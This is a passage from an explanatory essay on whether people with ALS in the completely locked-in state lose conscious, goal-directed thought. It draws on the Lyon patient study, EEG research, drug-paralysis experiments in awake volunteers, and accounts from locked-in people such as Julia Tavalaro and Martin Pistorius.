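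They also succeeded by trying to move their hands, which had produced no usable signal in the German man for 86 days. Perhaps a motor command stays strong for days after the hand stops moving and fades over years, or perhaps ALS had damaged the cells that issue it. The Columbia system has not yet allowed anyone to hold a conversation, and it was studied at only one hospital, but it needs only equipment that intensive-care units already have. Researchers could learn whether control fades in CLIS, and how quickly, by giving people with ALS a similar test every few months, starting while they can still move their eyes and continuing for years after they no longer can.

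## Two patients in Lyon whose brains had degenerated

Gobert and colleagues in Lyon repeatedly tested a man with ALS after he lost the ability to communicate, though they did not use neurofeedback. They reported in Communications Medicine in November 2025 that he could still follow instructions three months after his last communication but showed no sign of doing so about a year later. They also examined an older man once and found no reliable sign that he could follow instructions. Both men's brains had shrunk and were using unusually little energy. The team concluded that ALS can eventually damage consciousness itself. Some people whom doctors regard as completely locked in may therefore have a disorder of consciousness, meaning that their awareness is reduced or absent, as in the vegetative state.

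### The two men and their tests

Patient 1 was between 56 and 60 and had been ill for five years at his first assessment. He had used an eye tracker until the fourth year, and his relatives could still recognise his eye movements as they slowed. By March of the fifth year the movements were too weak for a neurologist to see reliably. Patient 2 was between 70 and 75 and had been ill for eight years. He had a dependable yes/no code until the end of the seventh year. Early in the eighth year he could still move his eyes on request, though only after strong prompting from a speech therapist.

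The usual bedside scale of consciousness relies on movement, so the team used tests that needed none. In the passive listening test, each man heard 2,000 sounds. Most were identical tones, but 280 were shorter tones and 60 were recordings of his own first name. A healthy brain reacts automatically to the shorter tones and shows a later response to the name as attention turns towards it.

In the active version, the odd tones differed in pitch. The man first had to ignore them by imagining something else, and then count them. The sounds were the same both times, so a difference in his brain's response would have to come from how he directed his attention.

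The men also tried the yes/no BCI that the same laboratory had tested on healthy volunteers and on patients who could still communicate. The team put 40 general-knowledge questions to Patient 1 and tried again a week later with slower words. Patient 2 had one session, which the team adapted because he was deaf in his left ear.

For the last active test, each man had to imagine walking from room to room in his own home. The team used a scanner to check whether this increased activity in the parahippocampal area, which helps people find their way. They also recorded EEG for about 24 hours and measured how much glucose each man's brain was using.

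| Test | Patient 1, three months after losing communication | Patient 1, more than a year after | Patient 2, about nine months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic response to odd tones | Present | Present | Present |
| Response to own name | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Counting odd tones on request | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Yes/no BCI | Not tried | At chance in two sessions, two months earlier | At chance |
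| Imagined walk through home | Not tried | No response | No response |
| Waking EEG | Normal | Abnormally slow | Weak, with disrupted sleep |
| Brain tissue | Not scanned | Shrunken frontal and temporal lobes | Shrunken throughout |
| Glucose use | Not scanned | Low throughout | Low throughout |

At his first assessment, Patient 1's brain responded strongly to the odd tones when he was supposed to count them, and the response disappeared when he was supposed to think of something else. He had evidently understood and followed both instructions. He was conscious and had goals, even if only the goal of doing what he was asked.

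His later failures with the BCI are weak evidence of a decline, because most of the patients who could still communicate had failed with it too. The software scored above chance on the calibration data but not in live use, which Gobert and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning it had learned noise. His lost response to counting is better evidence, since he had passed the same test before. The team recorded from 32 electrodes the second time and only seven the first, so poorer equipment is unlikely to explain the loss.

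Patient 2 has no earlier result for comparison. The team found one difference between his responses with and without attention, but it appeared at a single electrode and came late, about 750 milliseconds after the tone. They rejected it as inconsistent.

### What shrinkage and low metabolism indicate

To measure metabolism, the team injected a radioactive form of glucose and recorded where the brain took it up. Nerve cells use much of their glucose at synapses, the connections between them, so low uptake suggests that the synapses are fewer or less active. Compared with 37 healthy people, both men had low uptake throughout the brain, including the thalamus, a deep structure that helps keep the cortex active. Uptake was abnormal in every part of the frontal and parietal regions that combine information and support planning. Gobert and colleagues judged the pattern closer to the vegetative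 state than to ordinary frontotemporal dementia.

Low glucose uptake alone would be ambiguous, because healthy tissue also uses less glucose when it is inactive. Shrinkage is harder to explain by inactivity, since it usually means the brain has lost cells or connections. Given both findings, the two men's thinking was probably badly impaired.

But a scan cannot show how much a person can still think. One woman among the 11 patients whose autopsies Hayashi and colleagues reported could communicate until around the time of her death, although her brain was severely shrunken and weighed less than a kilogram. Her doctors recorded no cognitive or behavioural impairment, but nobody seems to have tested her thoroughly, so they may have missed some problems.

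The Lyon study has two gaps that make the scans harder to interpret. Nobody scanned Patient 1 at his first assessment, so his brain may already have shrunk when he was counting tones correctly. Gobert and colleagues also had no scans from ventilated people with ALS who could still communicate, so it is unclear how low metabolism can fall in late ALS before a person loses consciousness.

### Dementia as part of ALS

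Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain and changes behaviour, planning and language. *Beyond Motor Neuron Degeneration* (2026), a review of ALS's effects outside the motor system, describes growing support for the view that ALS and this dementia are forms of a single disease. Some people have mainly motor symptoms, some mainly cognitive ones, and many have both. Gobert and colleagues propose that a disorder of consciousness is the extreme end of this range.

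Milder problems are common well before CLIS. *ALS-specific cognitive and behavior changes associated with advancing disease stage in ALS* (Crockford, Newton and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of 161 patients and 80 healthy people. Among patients who needed help with breathing or feeding, only 19.6% had no cognitive or behavioural impairment. The researchers saw each patient once, so they could not show that any individual had declined.

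Iazzolino, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency and Early Predictors of Cognitive Deterioration in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, tested patients at diagnosis and retested 107 of them about a year later. Of the 67 whose thinking and behaviour was normal at diagnosis, 18 had declined, as had 13 of the 40 who already had some impairment. The true rate may be higher, because 44 other patients had died or become too ill to be retested.

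Apathy, or loss of initiative, is especially relevant to the extinction hypothesis. It was the most common behavioural change in Crockford's study, affecting 31% of patients. None of the 67 initially normal patients in the Italian study had an abnormal apathy score at diagnosis, but ten did a year later. Most patients in that study were only moderately disabled at the start, so they could still carry out many of their intentions. ALS can evidently weaken goal-directed behaviour in people who are not completely paralysed. Some of this apathy may be a reaction to illness, and carers may mistake reduced ability for reduced motivation.

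Gobert and colleagues compare the Lyon patients with people who have Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, in which thinking fails within months while breathing may remain normal. In ALS, breathing usually fails first, so few people live long enough for the damage to spread this far. The team suggests that some patients pass through a short period of true CLIS before developing a disorder of consciousness, while others may never develop one.

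### Disease or disuse

Gobert and colleagues also consider the extinction hypothesis, under which the paralysis would have caused the low metabolism and shrinkage. They say they cannot tell from their two cases which explanation is right.

Patient 1's decline fits either explanation. Suppose that extinction takes a year to reduce a response to 0.6% of its original strength, as in the slow version of the simple learning rule. About 28% would remain after three months and 0.4% after 13, so he could have passed the first assessment and failed the second even if the disease had not spread further.

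The lost response to his own name fits extinction less well. Turning towards one's name is largely automatic, and carers presumably kept saying his name before they spoke to him or touched him, so it still signalled what was coming even though he could not respond. Birbaumer and colleagues expected this kind of learning to survive paralysis. Its loss suggests a broader problem than the disappearance of goals, such as brain damage or low alertness.

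Other patients can help distinguish the effects of disease from those of disuse. If the disease destroys thought, brain damage should depend on the form of ALS, and people who have spent the same time in CLIS may differ greatly. If disuse is responsible, the decline should start when a person's actions stop having effects, worsen with time, and at least partly reverse when a device restores feedback.

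Among the 11 patients Hayashi and colleagues studied, the four with severely shrunken brains had lived without communication for 0, 67, 85 and 192 months, and the seven with heavier brains for 0, 1, 1, 36, 44, 49 and 70 months. The patients with severe shrinkage had usually gone longer without communication, as we would expect if disuse shrinks the brain.

If we compare each of the four patients with severe shrinkage to each of the seven without it, the patient with severe shrinkage had gone longer without communication in 20 of the 28 pairs, and had been ill longer in 24. With so few patients, either pattern could be due to chance.

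The woman whose brain had shrunk by the time she lost communication cannot have lost that tissue through years of disuse in CLIS. Another woman's cortex was preserved outside the motor area even after 70 months without communication. The two other patients whose nerve cells contained deposits of a protein called SOD1, as hers did, also had a preserved cortex outside the motor area. If disuse alone caused the shrinkage, the type of protein should make no difference.

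But a preserved cortex does not guarantee normal thinking. All 11 patients had moderate or severe damage to the reticular formation, a brainstem network that helps keep people awake. Someone with a healthy cortex could still be too drowsy to answer.

*ALS patients with ability to communicate after long-term mechanical ventilation* (Mochizuki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2016) describes three people who had survived on ventilators for about 30 years. Degeneration was confined to the motor neurons, and the core of the brainstem was intact, so decades of ventilation need not damage the rest of the brain. These cases are not evidence against disuse as a cause of degeneration, because all three people could still communicate. Communication may have protected their brains, but their disease had progressed slowly from the start, so it seems more likely that a milder form of ALS spared both their brains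 and their ability to communicate.

Immobility could also harm the brain without extinguishing thought first. *Severe brain atrophy after long-term survival seen in siblings* (Ueno, Kobatake and colleagues, 2011) describes a brother and sister with inherited ALS whose brains had shrunk severely about 20 years after onset. The shrinkage seemed to accelerate ten years after they went on ventilators. The researchers suggest that long confinement to bed may have disturbed the circulation of fluid around the brain.

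ALS can cut off sensation as well as movement. Shimizu, Nakayama and colleagues (2023), in *Somatosensory pathway dysfunction in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, stimulated a nerve in the arm and found that the responses in the spinal cord and brain were severely affected in patients with CLIS. If a lack of sensation contributes to the loss of thought, ALS may cause that loss both by cutting off sensation and by damaging the brain directly. Holding the patient's hand may not make up for the lack of sensation, because the patient may not feel it.

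The case of the woman who used an implant for seven years is further evidence against disuse as the main cause, because she began to lose control while the device still responded to her. Vansteensel and colleagues also found that the signal from her attempted hand movements had weakened steadily for years, even while she used the device for most of the day. The growing gap between her shrinking brain and the electrodes probably caused part of this decline.

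The German man who learned to spell by changing a tone showed the recovery that the disuse explanation predicts. His brain scan was normal, though, so his success is also consistent with the disease explanation. He needed 12 days from the start of neurofeedback to match a target tone. Neither Lyon patient had more than two BCI sessions, so the Lyon study did not test whether feedback could restore control.

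Disease is the better explanation for the Lyon patients, because it accounts for the widespread shrinkage and the large differences between people in CLIS. Disuse may still have made their condition worse. Neurofeedback training would distinguish the two explanations best in people with SOD1-related ALS who have been in CLIS for several years, because their brains may be well preserved. If they are awake during training, the disease explanation predicts that many will learn, while extinction predicts that most will struggle, at least at first.

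### Sleep and brain rhythms in CLIS

The best evidence for a decline with time in CLIS comes from EEG. Zilio, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues (2023), in *Altered brain dynamics index levels of arousal in complete locked-in syndrome*, measured the complexity of the signal, which is higher when the signal is less repetitive. Complexity averaged 0.52 in awake, healthy people, 0.29 in deep sleep and 0.25 under the anaesthetic sevoflurane. Ten people in CLIS averaged 0.34, compared with 0.55 in the healthy people tested alongside them.

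Repeated recordings from three men suggested that complexity falls with time in CLIS. It averaged 0.34 in a man who had been in CLIS for five years when the recordings began, 0.37 in a man who had been in it for one year, and 0.50 in the German man who later spelled with his implant, who was just entering it. Zilio and colleagues suggest that reduced alertness could help explain the extinction of goal-directed thinking.

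The trend rests on three people with different histories, and a longer time in CLIS usually means a longer illness. The complexity of the German man's 19 recordings hardly varied over 16 months, although he entered CLIS during that period. This suggests that complete paralysis does not immediately dull the brain, but he regained feedback too soon for his case to show the effect of years without it.

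In *Electroencephalography of completely locked-in state patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Maruyama, Yoshimura and colleagues also found fewer fast brain rhythms in ten people in CLIS. These appear to be the same ten people, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Fast rhythms tended to be weaker in patients who had been ill longer, but the link was not statistically significant.

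Maruyama and colleagues point out that too much or too little ventilation can slow the EEG. In healthy people, muscles near the electrodes add fast electrical activity to the EEG, so part of the difference may come from paralysed muscles rather than the brain. Paralysis is unlikely to explain all of it, because Zilio and colleagues found normal complexity in a woman with LIS.

Sleep also varies between patients. According to Maruyama and colleagues, all ten of their patients had a regular daily pattern of waking and deep sleep, but Soekadar and colleagues found fragmented deep sleep in the man they followed as he progressed into CLIS. Both Lyon patients still had deep sleep, mostly at night. That does not prove that they were aware by day, since *Narrative Review*, a survey of EEG in disorders of consciousness, reports deep sleep in 30% of patients in the vegetative state and 80% of those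 in a minimally conscious state.

### What the Lyon tests could have missed

No existing test can prove that a person is unaware. Gobert and colleagues acknowledge this and present their diagnosis as a hypothesis that several kinds of evidence support. The three active tests are not fully independent. Each man had to hear and understand the instructions, stay awake and make an effort, so one problem could have caused him to fail all three. The automatic responses to odd tones show that sounds reached the cortex, but not that either man understood speech.

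Some of the tests may have been too weak to detect an effort. The scan of Patient 1's imagined walk compared only two images, one at rest and one during the task. Patient 2 repeated the task ten times, which made an effort easier to detect, but he had to sustain it for 45 seconds each time.

The team could not rule out that either man was asleep during some tests, because they did not record EEG continuously during every one. On the day of his long recording, Patient 2 was in deep sleep between about 4.45 and 6 p.m. and awake around midnight. The team argues that sleep is unlikely to explain every failure, because the men slept deeply mainly at night and their waking EEG was also abnormal.

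Timing matters most for Patient 2, whom the team assessed only once and could easily have seen on a bad day. Zilio and colleagues recorded one woman in CLIS 35 times, and her EEG complexity varied between sessions more than six times as much as that of a man with ALS who could still move.

Gobert and colleagues write that once tests like theirs have confirmed impaired consciousness in CLIS, nobody should expect communication to return. Two patients are too few to justify such a firm prognosis, especially as neither had prolonged training with feedback. The team also advises warning people with ALS, before a tracheostomy, that they may eventually lose consciousness. That advice needs much less evidence. People can say what treatment they would want at that stage only while they can still communicate.

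## Volunteers paralysed by drugs while awake

ALS had paralysed the two Lyon patients and also damaged their brains, so neither case can show what paralysis does by itself. Neuromuscular blockade, which is paralysis by a drug such as curare, has little or no direct effect on the brain, and the person can still hear, see and feel. If thinking needs tiny movements from one moment to the next, as Margaret Washburn's theory suggests, a healthy person should stop thinking soon after the drug takes effect.

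### Answering questions under a block

In the 1940s doctors disagreed about whether curare also dulled the mind, and some gave it to surgical patients without an anaesthetic. The anaesthetist Scott Smith tested this on himself in January 1946. *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, a 2022 podcast episode by Curious Clinicians, retells his published timeline. Colleagues began injecting purified curare at 2.11 p.m. By 2.20 Smith could not speak, but he could still nod and twitch his fingers. At 2.26 he could not open his eyelids or breathe unaided, but he was still signalling correct answers. His colleagues put a breathing tube into his windpipe at 2.45 and began to reverse the drug at 2.51.

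Smith's signals show that he was thinking clearly when he was nearly paralysed. For the last few minutes, when he could not signal, the only evidence is what he remembered afterwards.

Later experimenters inflated a blood-pressure cuff around one arm before injecting the drug, so that the volunteer could still signal with that hand. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm while the rest of the body is paralysed, but it also cuts off the blood supply, so the hand soon stops working too.

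*Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* (Gandevia, Killian and colleagues, 1993) describes three people paralysed this way, who could signal with their fingers for the first 20 to 30 minutes. Strong electrical stimulation of the nerves to the diaphragm and a foot muscle produced no response, which showed that the block was complete elsewhere. The researchers let carbon dioxide build up in the volunteers' breath and asked them to rate their breathlessness on a ten-point scale. The volunteers became severely breathless at about the same carbon dioxide level as before the injection. To give those ratings, they had to attend to a feeling, judge how strong it was and decide on a number.

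The largest of these groups consisted of ten anaesthesia professionals, who received two paralysing drugs in turn, suxamethonium and rocuronium, and answered questions with hand signals. Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) published their accounts in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a review of such experiments, the volunteers felt "a profound heaviness throughout the body" under suxamethonium, but could not tell paralysis under rocuronium from lying comfortably at rest. The suxamethonium wore off by itself, and the team reversed the rocuronium with another drug.

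A volunteer who can still move one hand is locked in, but not completely, because a decision to answer still has an effect. The hand signals are good evidence that people can think without moving the rest of the body, but they don't show what happens to thought when the whole body is paralysed. To study that, researchers have to rely on what volunteers remember after the drug wears off.

### Why some volunteers panicked

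Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, report that their six volunteers felt alert, curious and physically comfortable, and conclude that planned paralysis is pleasant if the person gets enough air. They cite earlier reports in support, including Smith's and a 1993 report by Topulos, Lansing and Banzett. But anxiety was common among the ten anaesthesia professionals, and one said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die."

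It is odd to cite Smith's report as pleasant, because thirty years later he remembered choking, a feeling of drowning and a panic so strong that he felt almost psychotic. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) cites the same 1947 paper as evidence that complete paralysis is traumatic. Smith's breathing probably explains much of the difference. He had no breathing tube for more than half an hour after the first injection, and Gandevia's results show that paralysis doesn't take away the hunger for air. The Whitham volunteers had a ventilator, which the team had adjusted for their comfort by following their hand signals.

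Surgical patients who wake up while paralysed by drugs have a much worse experience than the volunteers. In a British audit that Pandit describes, about one patient in 8,000 was accidentally aware when doctors had used a paralysing drug, compared with one in 136,000 when they had not. Only the paralysed patients suffered psychological trauma, and many found being unable to move worse than pain.

Pandit's explanation relies on the efference copy, a copy of a movement command that the brain uses to predict the result of the movement. When the patient tries to move and nothing happens, the result doesn't match the prediction. Pandit argues that this mismatch rouses the brain, which sends stronger and stronger commands without effect. The mismatch can't cause terror on its own, because Whitham's volunteers repeatedly tried to move their eyes and stayed relaxed. They knew why they could not move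 and that the paralysis would soon end.

This early arousal counts against the idea that paralysis immediately quiets the mind. Anaesthetists once believed something similar, and the Liverpool technique relied on deep paralysis and less anaesthetic. Pandit writes that the technique is now discredited. The arousal doesn't refute the extinction hypothesis, though. A rat whose lever stops delivering food often presses harder for a while before it gives up, and a patient's frantic attempts to move could be the same kind of burst.

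### Moving a light without moving the eyes

Whitham and colleagues used paralysis to find out whether trying to move has effects that a person can perceive. When someone's eyes turn to the right, the image of a lamp slides across the retina, yet the lamp does not seem to move. On the efference-copy account, the brain allows for the movement it has just ordered. In simplified form,

$$\text{perceived direction} = \text{direction relative to the line of sight} + \text{intended eye position}$$

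Suppose the lamp is straight ahead and the eyes turn 10 degrees to the right. The lamp is now 10 degrees to the left of the line of sight, and −10 + 10 = 0, so it still seems to be straight ahead. If the eyes are paralysed, the command to turn is sent but the image doesn't move. The sum is then 0 + 10, so the lamp should seem to jump 10 degrees to the right, the direction the person tried to look.

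The volunteers, five men and a woman, reclined in a chair in Adelaide. Electrodes around their eyes showed no movement, and an investigator held up their eyelids with a soft probe. In the light, the team asked them to look back and forth between two people standing at the edges of their vision. When four of the six tried to look at a face, they saw it as clearly as if their eyes had turned to it. A fifth, who practised meditation, saw the whole room move. The sixth noticed neither effect.

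The faces probably only seemed clear. The team asked the last three volunteers to read a sentence in large print. One could make out only a few words in the middle, another could read nothing, and a displaced contact lens spoiled the third volunteer's test.

The room then went dark except for a light two millimetres across, about a metre away. Three volunteers saw it move in the direction they were trying to look. A fourth saw it move only when he tried to look towards where he remembered the two people standing. The other two saw no movement. Three volunteers found they could move the light at will and used it to draw circles, triangles, squares and a spiral. Writing a signature was difficult because the light jerked too far for small letters.

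The difference between light and darkness fits the theory. In a lit room, everything in view stays still, which is strong evidence that the eyes have not moved. A single point of light gives the brain much less evidence, so the command has more influence. Whitham and colleagues cite an earlier group who also saw a light move in darkness but not in a lit room, though that group's subjects were only partly paralysed.

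The volunteers' testimony has weaknesses. They described what they had seen only after about 40 minutes of sedation and recovery, and they knew the purpose of the main study and that someone would ask whether the light had moved. Still, nobody had told them what the others had seen, and it is hard to see why anyone would invent a light that overshot and trembled. Most likely, trying to look changed what they saw, even though their eyes did not move.

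This matters for the extinction hypothesis because its learning rule depends on thoughts having no effect at all. A person in CLIS who tries to look to one side might still see something change, if their eyes are open and healthy and the brain regions that control them still work. But the effect may be worth very little to them, since seeing a light appear to move doesn't bring a nurse or a blanket. The brain also learned to allow for eye movements over decades of making them, and might unlearn this if the eyes never moved again.

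Other attempts to move affect the body. When Gandevia's paralysed volunteers tried to grip with a hand, their heart rate rose by 7 to 15 beats a minute and their blood pressure rose too, about as much as when they had really gripped. If the same is true of rats, Neal Miller's paralysed rats could have changed their heart rate by trying to move.

*What do fully paralyzed awake humans feel when they attempt to move?* (1993) reports that four completely paralysed people tried as hard as they could to breathe in and to contract their hand muscles. None of them remembered feeling force, great effort or heaviness, which people do feel when a limb is only weak. Evidently, a paralysed person can form an intention and act on it as far as the nerves allow, with almost no feeling of doing so.

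### How muscles distort measures of awareness

A completely paralysed person's EEG lacks the fast activity that muscles normally add, so it could look abnormal even if their brain is healthy. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, using recordings made in Adelaide between 2006 and 2008, apparently from the same six volunteers as in the eye experiment.

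The team compared normal wakefulness, wakefulness under a complete block, and deep sedation under a complete block. They cut two minutes of EEG from each state into overlapping five-second segments. For each measure, they trained software on data from five people to tell normal wakefulness from sedation, then tested it on the sixth. The training data included no segments from people who were awake and paralysed. If a measure tracks awareness, the software should classify such segments as normal wakefulness.

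Most of the measures failed. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a signal repeats itself, separated normal wakefulness from sedation almost perfectly but misclassified all the awake paralysed segments as unaware. Gamma power, the strength of the fastest rhythms, misclassified 99% of them. Alpha power, the strength of rhythms between 8 and 13 cycles a second, did best, misclassifying 7%, but with only six volunteers its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The volunteers received only one sedative, propofol, and other anaesthetics affect alpha rhythms differently.

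Average complexity was 0.84 in normal wakefulness, 0.62 in awake paralysis and 0.55 under sedation. By this measure, awake paralysis was much closer to sedation than to normal wakefulness. The fall during paralysis was greatest at the edge of the scalp, near the large muscles, which suggests that lost muscle activity caused it.

Halder and colleagues could not check that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, because by then the cuff was off and the volunteers could not signal. That uncertainty does not explain the errors on the awake volunteers.

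Commercial anaesthesia monitors make similar mistakes. The bispectral index runs from 0 to 100, and anaesthetists aim for below 60 during surgery. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the index fell to a median of 66 under suxamethonium and 73 under rocuronium in the ten awake volunteers, although the only change in their unprocessed EEG was the loss of signals from muscle activity and eye movement. The lowest reading was 44. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, played EEGs recorded during awake paralysis into another monitor, and 42% of its readings were in the range for anaesthesia.

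These results weaken one of the arguments for reduced awareness in CLIS. Zilio and colleagues found that complexity was 38% lower in ten people in CLIS than in healthy people. In the Adelaide volunteers, paralysis alone lowered complexity by 26%. The two teams recorded and processed their signals differently, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but missing muscle activity could account for much of the difference between people in CLIS and healthy people.

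Loss of muscle tension probably doesn't account for all of the low complexity scores in CLIS, because the German man who later spelled with an implant had near-normal complexity as he entered CLIS, when he could barely move his eyes. The normal score of the woman with LIS is weaker evidence, because someone with LIS may still have enough tension in the face and scalp to raise the score.

Below 15 cycles a second, however, the EEGs of the awake volunteers looked much the same with and without the block, and the alpha rhythm was still prominent. Lost muscle activity therefore can't easily explain the slow rhythms of the four patients in the retracted study or of the first Lyon patient, but disease, drowsiness or poor ventilation could explain them.

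The counting test in Lyon avoids the problem altogether, because the patient is equally paralysed whether he is counting the tones or ignoring them.

### Minutes of paralysis and years of it

The drug experiments show that people can think, judge and intend while briefly unable to move, but they did not test the effects of years without movement.

A volunteer who tries to look at something every five seconds for five minutes makes 60 attempts. If none of them had any effect, the simple learning rule with α = 0.05 would leave less than 5% of the response at the end. When people stay willing and able to follow instructions under a block, that is therefore some evidence against very fast extinction. Under the slow version of the rule, in which a response takes a year to fade, 96% would remain, and no experiment of this length could detect such a small loss.

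The evidence is limited even against fast extinction of goal-directed thought, because the volunteers expected to move again within the hour and a person in CLIS does not. People in CLIS may also have lost some hearing or touch, which the drugs leave intact.

Researchers could not ethically keep a healthy volunteer paralysed for months. Doctors sometimes paralyse intensive-care patients for days, but they also sedate them, so those patients cannot show what longer paralysis does to a fully awake mind.

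## What locked-in people say about their own thinking

Locked-in people can describe their thinking only if they can communicate, which limits what their testimony shows about the extinction hypothesis. Someone who can blink "yes" still has thoughts with consequences. She may have to spell for several minutes to ask for a blanket, but she gets it. Her goal-directed thinking should therefore survive whether or not the hypothesis is true.

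Testimony is more useful if it covers a period when the person's thoughts had little effect on anyone. The drug volunteers experienced this for only minutes. A few people have spent years conscious while everyone around them believed they were unconscious, and others have recovered from days or weeks of near-total paralysis.

### People who can still answer

Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, had a brainstem stroke in 1995, after which he could move little except his left eyelid. He dictated his memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. He composed and memorized each passage before she arrived. He also imagined journeys, and meals he could no longer eat. The book is hard to reconcile with Washburn's view that whatever interferes with tentative movements inhibits all thinking.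 But Bauby's planning still had an effect, because he could dictate the passages he had prepared.

In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of the French association for LIS. Each person rated their life from +5, as good as the best period they remembered before LIS, to −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever had. Of the 65 usable replies, 47 gave a rating of zero or above, which the team classed as happy, and 18 gave a negative rating.

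The 65 respondents were 39% of the people who received the questionnaire. If none of the others were happy, the share of happy people would be 28% rather than 72%. That assumption is extreme, but Bruno and colleagues suspect that the unhappiest people were the least likely to reply. Respondents also needed a helper to pass on their answers, and may have wanted to sound cheerful in front of that helper. Many were much less paralysed than the term "locked-in" suggests, since 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some limb movement.

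Even accurate happiness scores would be weak evidence of whether respondents still had goals. The researchers suggest that happy respondents had adjusted their needs and values to their condition, while unhappy ones could not let go of the needs of their earlier lives. But someone who had gradually stopped wanting things might also report being content.

The questions about the future are more relevant, because answering them requires a person to imagine something that has not happened and decide what they would want. If their heart stopped, 58% did not want doctors to revive them, and neither did about half of the happy group. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it.

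People who had been in LIS longer tended to be happier. If reduced influence over events wore people down, we might expect the opposite. But unhappy people may die sooner, which would leave happier people to answer the survey. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, partly avoided this problem by following the same people over six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of the 39 people who answered in both 2007 and 2013 reported a stable or better quality of life. That figure still excludes anyone who died between the two surveys.

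Most of this research is about people locked in by stroke. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 people in Poland with LIS caused by ALS. But researchers can interview such people only until their last movement fails, which is when the extinction of goal-directed thought is supposed to begin.

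For *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?* (2026), van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues emailed questions to seven people with LIS and one who had recovered from it, who typed their answers over 23 to 79 days. One man with ALS wrote that joining a group conversation sometimes "seems like it is not worth the effort", but that he had to make the effort if he wanted to take part. Slow communication had made joining in less worthwhile for him, but he still had things to say.

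The team also interviewed eight relatives, three of whom were close to someone who had lost all ability to communicate. One daughter said she found herself filling in what her mother wanted, as if they were talking. She also said, "I no longer see my mother." She was describing a change in how she saw her mother, whose thinking might not have changed at all. A carer's impression that a person has gone is therefore poor evidence that the person's goal-directed thought has been extinguished.

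The surveys and interviews show that people can keep their goals through many years of severe paralysis. They are not evidence against any of the three versions of the hypothesis, because all three concern people whose thoughts no longer have effects.

### Julia Tavalaro

Julia Tavalaro was 31 when two strokes in August 1966 left her in a coma. She regained consciousness in a New York hospital for long-term patients, but the staff took about six years to realise it. *Julia Understands Everything* (Meyer, 1995) tells her story from medical records, the memories of relatives and carers, and 450 hours of conversation in which Tavalaro picked out letters with her eyes.

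Tavalaro could move her eyes, move her head very slightly, and scream, so she was not completely paralysed. Her attempts to communicate therefore had effects, but rarely the ones she wanted. The nurses, for example, took her screaming as a sign that her mind had gone.

She kept inventing ways to get attention. One morning she thought she might be able to bite, and she tried it when a nurse put two fingers in her mouth to clean her teeth. Later she remembered that a newspaper story about a murder had once made her feel sick, so she went over the details until she vomited, hoping somebody would understand. Choosing a memory for its effect on her body was goal-directed thought.

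She also thought about things that could not affect anyone. She pictured each room of her house and what she had done there with her baby daughter. She wondered what games the girl liked now, and she imagined elaborate ways to take revenge on her husband.

Other parts of Tavalaro's account fit the extinction hypothesis much better. Her sister Joan noticed that Tavalaro reacted to dirty jokes, and the two agreed on one blink for "yes" and two for "no". The doctors were not convinced. When Joan brought Tavalaro's husband to see the code, Tavalaro just lay there. Sometimes she was too tense to move at such moments, but at others, Meyer writes, trying "did not seem to be worth it anymore".

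She began to withdraw, and sounds and sights stopped registering. She spent weeks or months going over her life, looking for whatever she had done to deserve this. She eventually decided that nothing she had done was bad enough, and then her mind went "blank". Her description closely fits the hypothesis that thought fades after repeated failure, although severe depression could feel the same.

The blankness passed, and she decided to end her life. She made repeated attempts, which the nurses mistook for accidents, and abandoned one method after more than 20 failures. She still wanted to die after repeated failure had stopped her attempts.

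Around the mid-1970s, a speech therapist named Arlene Kraat came to Tavalaro's bed and spoke to her as if she could understand. Tavalaro had withdrawn so far that she took a while to notice, but during that first visit she closed her eyes on request, blinked twice, and blinked at J when Kraat asked for the first letter of her name. Extinguished responses can return this quickly once they get results again. Tavalaro seems to have lost the habit of trying but kept the ability to want and plan.

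Tavalaro's occasional successes may have helped her keep trying. Animals rewarded only now and then usually keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Tavalaro had her sister's visits, and biting a nurse at least made the nurse scream. A person in CLIS would have no such successes, so they might give up sooner and more completely.

### Martin Pistorius

Martin Pistorius fell ill in South Africa at 12, probably with a brain infection, and gradually lost the ability to move by himself, make eye contact and speak. Doctors told his parents that he was as good as not there. He began to wake up about two years later, but roughly ten more years passed before an aromatherapist at his care home became convinced that he understood her.

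In *How my mind came back to life*, a talk about those years, Pistorius recalls that other people decided what he ate and when, and whether he lay on his side or sat strapped into a wheelchair. He received care regardless of what he wanted, so his wishes no longer affected what happened to him. He says he had "no dreams, no hope, nothing to look forward to", and that his desires were "constricted, stifled and muted". His account comes closer than Tavalaro's to describing goals that faded because they had no effect.

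But the emptiness was partly deliberate. According to Spokane Public Radio's *Trapped In His Body For 12 Years, A Man Breaks Free* (2015), he had thoughts such as "No one will ever love me", and decided that his only escape was to leave his thoughts behind. He became very good at it. He practised until it brought relief, which is operant learning, except that both the response and the reward were inside his head. Not thinking about his other goals was itself a goal, and he could still achieve it.

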